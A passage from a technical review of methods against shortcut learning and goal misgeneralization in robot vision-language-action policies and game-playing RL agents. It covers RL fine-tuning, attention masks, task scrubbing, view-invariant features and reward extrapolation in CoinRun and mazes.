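| Reinforcement learning, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million steps | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| Continued from the imitation adapter, 1 million steps | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 |
| Fresh adapter with a temporary pull towards the imitation policy, 1 million steps | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

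Almost all of the benefit was in execution and language. Continuing from the imitation adapter gave a better policy than starting fresh in every category except execution. There, a million steps of practice raised success only from 46% to 51%. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter closely fitted to the demonstrations is harder to change through reward alone.

The study's best method at a million steps penalized the new policy when its action probabilities differed from the imitation policy's. The penalty stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then shrank to zero over the next 200,000. This method needed half the practice to reach the same average as ordinary reinforcement learning. The results come from one or two training runs per method, and the execution category does not show how much of the difference is due to object positions.

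### When reward leaves the habit in place

In both of those experiments, the object's position varied during training. Chen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in LIBERO, where each object stays in almost the same place. They trained a π0.5 policy on the standard demonstrations, then ran 40 rounds of PPO in the original scenes, rewarding the policy for completing the original instructions.

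Success during this training rose from about 80% to 88%. But when objects had swapped places, success barely changed from before the training to after it. It stayed at 55.4% in the Spatial suite and went from 23.8% to 22.4% in Object, 40.2% to 40.4% in Goal, and 15.2% to 16.0% in Long.

An arm that goes to the usual place earns the full reward in every training scene, so the reward does not discourage this shortcut. Further training can make the movement more reliable without teaching the policy to locate the object. Random exploration may take the arm to other places, but it earns no more reward there.

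Chen and colleagues applied the same practice to two policies that had learned from rearranged scenes. Both kept most of their advantage. In the Object suite, for example, they still succeeded after a swap in more than 68% of episodes. But in the Long suite, the practice lowered both policies' success after a swap. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that reinforcement learning strengthens a positional habit, plausibly because the original scenes rewarded only the usual layout. However, each policy had a single training run, so the drop could be due to chance.

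Tang and colleagues' reasoning model, described earlier, handled swaps much better after training in similar scenes, so a model's existing abilities may matter more than whether its training uses a reward.

Reinforcement learning can also change how much a model uses an image. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used it to train a vision-language model in four simulated environments, including a grid with holes to avoid. The model's accuracy on questions about images of those environments rose by up to about 11 percentage points, while a model trained on expert actions did not improve. During reinforcement learning, the average attention to an image token rose from 0.34 to 0.36 times the overall average, and attention to text fell slightly. Artificially raising the untrained model's attention to the image reproduced part of the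 improvement. This might help explain why policies trained with rewards respond better to an object's current position, but the shift in attention was small and the experiments did not involve robot policies.

### Blurring positions inside a game-playing network

Changing the network's internal signals can make exact positions less useful without changing the game. Bertoin and Rachelson's method does this by swapping neighbouring values in the output of the last convolutional layer, only during training. It visits the positions in random order and, with a set probability, swaps the values at each position with those at an adjacent one. It applies the same swaps to every channel, so the features of one object stay together.

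The researchers applied this only to the actor. They reasoned that the critic's estimates are needed only for situations that occur in training, so memorization by the critic does little harm. Raileanu and Fergus, by contrast, argue that a critic can push a shared network towards features of individual levels.

Bertoin and Rachelson trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on the full range of levels. Swapping reduced the gap between training and test scores by 30% on average. In the ordinary maze game, where the cheese can be anywhere, it raised the test score from 5.1 to 5.9 out of 10, still far below the training score of close to 10. In CoinRun the test score rose only from 9.0 to 9.1. In CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder, swapping lowered test scores, and training scores also fell by 15% to 23%.

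When swaps could move values anywhere in the image, agents still did better than with ordinary PPO but worse than with local swaps, because an agent needs to know roughly where things are.

The same restriction probably limits how much the method can weaken a positional shortcut. The last convolutional layer of the IMPALA network has an 8 by 8 grid, so moving a value by one cell shifts it by an eighth of the screen. This could make cheese in the corner look like cheese a few squares away, but rarely like cheese in the opposite corner. The main tests used new levels without deliberately moving the goal away from its training location, so they do not show how well the method works against this kind of shortcut.

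### Teaching a robot where to look

A similar idea for robots is to train the policy to attend to the objects that matter. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, first trained a small network to predict a mask for each image, with values near 1 on the robot and the objects needed for the task, and near 0 elsewhere. To create the training examples, people marked the relevant regions in one frame of a video, and software extended the marks to the other frames.

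The robot policy still sees the complete image. During training, an additional penalty compares its attention with the mask. If $a_i$ is the policy's average attention to image patch $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's average value there, the penalty is

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}-\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy distributes its attention in the same proportions as the mask. In more than half of the 20,000 training steps, the penalty conflicted with learning the right movements, so the researchers removed the conflicting part of its influence. The mask network is not needed after training, so it does not slow the robot down.

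The researchers then added three to five irrelevant objects to the scenes of eight simulated tasks. The average success rate of π0.5, trained by imitation, rose from 41% without the penalty to 71% with it. On five tasks with a real arm and unfamiliar distractions, the average rose from 27% to 53%. Success also improved in the familiar scenes, from 83% to 88% in simulation. The main drawback is the labelling required, and the method can fail when the mask network misclassifies what is relevant.

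These tests added distractions but did not deliberately move the target away from its usual place. If the target is always in the same part of the image during training, so is the mask. A policy could then keep the penalty low by always attending to that part of the image, without learning to find the target.

Attention also doesn't fully show what controls an action. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, researchers penalized all attention from the action tokens to the image, hoping to make policies rely more on the instruction. When they tested π0 with the camera views from two training tasks swapped, it still attempted the task associated with the view in 68% of episodes.

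### Making a visual cue unreliable

The same researchers had more success with a method they call task scrubbing. They attached a classifier and trained it to identify the task from the policy's visual features alone. The part of the network that produces those features receives the opposite training signal, so it learns to make the classifier fail. The visual signs of the task therefore keep changing during training, while the instruction still identifies the task reliably.

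The table shows success rates and shortcut rates (in per cent) before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. All the policies learned by imitation from two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint.

| Policy | Completed the instructed task, views swapped | Attempted the task that matched the view | Success with familiar views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
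| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The average for π0.5 combines three training runs with different results. Scrubbing worked in two, but in the third the policy still followed the view about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also lowered π0.5's score by 21 percentage points with the familiar views, and by 40 points in another simulator where the background colour indicated the task.

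A new classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so the cue remained and the policy had apparently learned to give it less weight. The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments involved only two tasks at a time. The researchers also chose the scrubbing strength for each policy partly by the policy's success in the swapped condition, which requires already knowing about the shortcut.

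An object's position would be harder to remove as a cue than a camera view. If the arrangement of objects identifies the task, the classifier will use that arrangement, and the policy will learn to obscure the same information the arm needs to reach the right place.

### Predicting what stays the same across views

Kim and colleagues, whose VLA attempted the wrong task when they swapped the camera views, proposed separating the task from the scene's appearance. They altered the viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality of robot videos. They then trained one network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same video, and another to give similar outputs for different videos with the same alteration. They also added a penalty for information shared between the two networks' outputs.

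The robot policy then learned to predict the first network's output for the next part of the video. It chose its movements based on this prediction and on features of the current image that were trained to carry less information about the viewpoint or background.

In the swapped-view test, success rose from 0% to 58%, and the degree of shortcut learning fell from 0.73 to 0.05. Predicting the future was not enough by itself, since a policy that predicted ordinary video features, which mixed the task with its appearance, still had a success rate of 0% and a degree of shortcut learning of 0.65. On a real robot, success after swapping the pairs of colour and viewpoint rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the current video features instead of predicting future ones reached 83.3%, so separating the task from its appearance seems to account for most of the reduction in shortcut learning.

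Kim and colleagues warn that removing visual information can reduce performance in familiar scenes. Their policy scored 81.6% on the standard LIBERO tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 95.3%. But a control policy without the separation, which had the same basic design and used the same altered videos, scored 82.0%, so most of the difference from OpenVLA-OFT probably has another cause. Across changes in camera, lighting, background and noise, their policy scored 69.1% and the control scored 38.2%.

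The method can remove only the kinds of variation its designers choose to alter. Kim and colleagues say it does not cover biases in object layout. Moving an object in a video would also change the movement the arm has to make, so the policy should not treat the two versions as the same.

### Leaving out an input

A simpler option is to withhold an input that makes the shortcut easy. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues removed the robot's readings of its own position. These readings can reveal how far the arm is through a familiar movement, which lets a policy continue that movement without checking where the object is. *When Listening Becomes Easier* cites this work as evidence that removing such an input can improve generalization, but warns that other tasks may need the missing information. Another method, AC-VLA, withholds the wrist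 camera's images only while the gripper is closed, so the policy can still use them to find and grasp an object.

### When the training levels cannot change

The masks, task labels and altered videos all add information about what matters. Some added information is necessary when training never separates two goals, for example if every CoinRun coin is at the end of its level.

Armstrong and colleagues' retrained CoinRun agent used ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". ACE extends the training reward to new situations in several ways, each giving a candidate goal that fits the training levels, such as reaching the coin or reaching the end wall. The agent received no new reward information from levels with moved coins, but it still collected moved coins more often than an ordinary agent did.

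When a new level places the coin in the middle, it is clear that "coin" and "end" are now different goals, but not which one earns the reward. A person or a built-in preference has to decide which one does.

Sometimes an agent could avoid choosing between candidate goals by pursuing both. A mouse could visit the corner and then go to the cheese. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a detour of 40 steps would reduce its discounted reward by only about 4%. This would not work if pursuing one goal ruled out the other, as when a robot has to choose which of two objects to put in a box.

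A language model can supply the missing preference. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had a language model examine a maze agent's policy and suggest situations in which the agent might fail. They ran the agent in those situations, asked the language model which behaviour it preferred, and trained a reward model on its answers. They then used this reward model to train the agent further in the original mazes.

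The language model supplies the extra information here by inferring what the task is probably about from its training on human text and the description it receives. The method also needs mazes that reveal the agent's mistake, even if the agent does not train on them. The improvement was greatest when the original mazes already distinguished the two goals to some extent. This is expected because even a perfect reward model cannot correct the agent in mazes where both goals earn the same reward.
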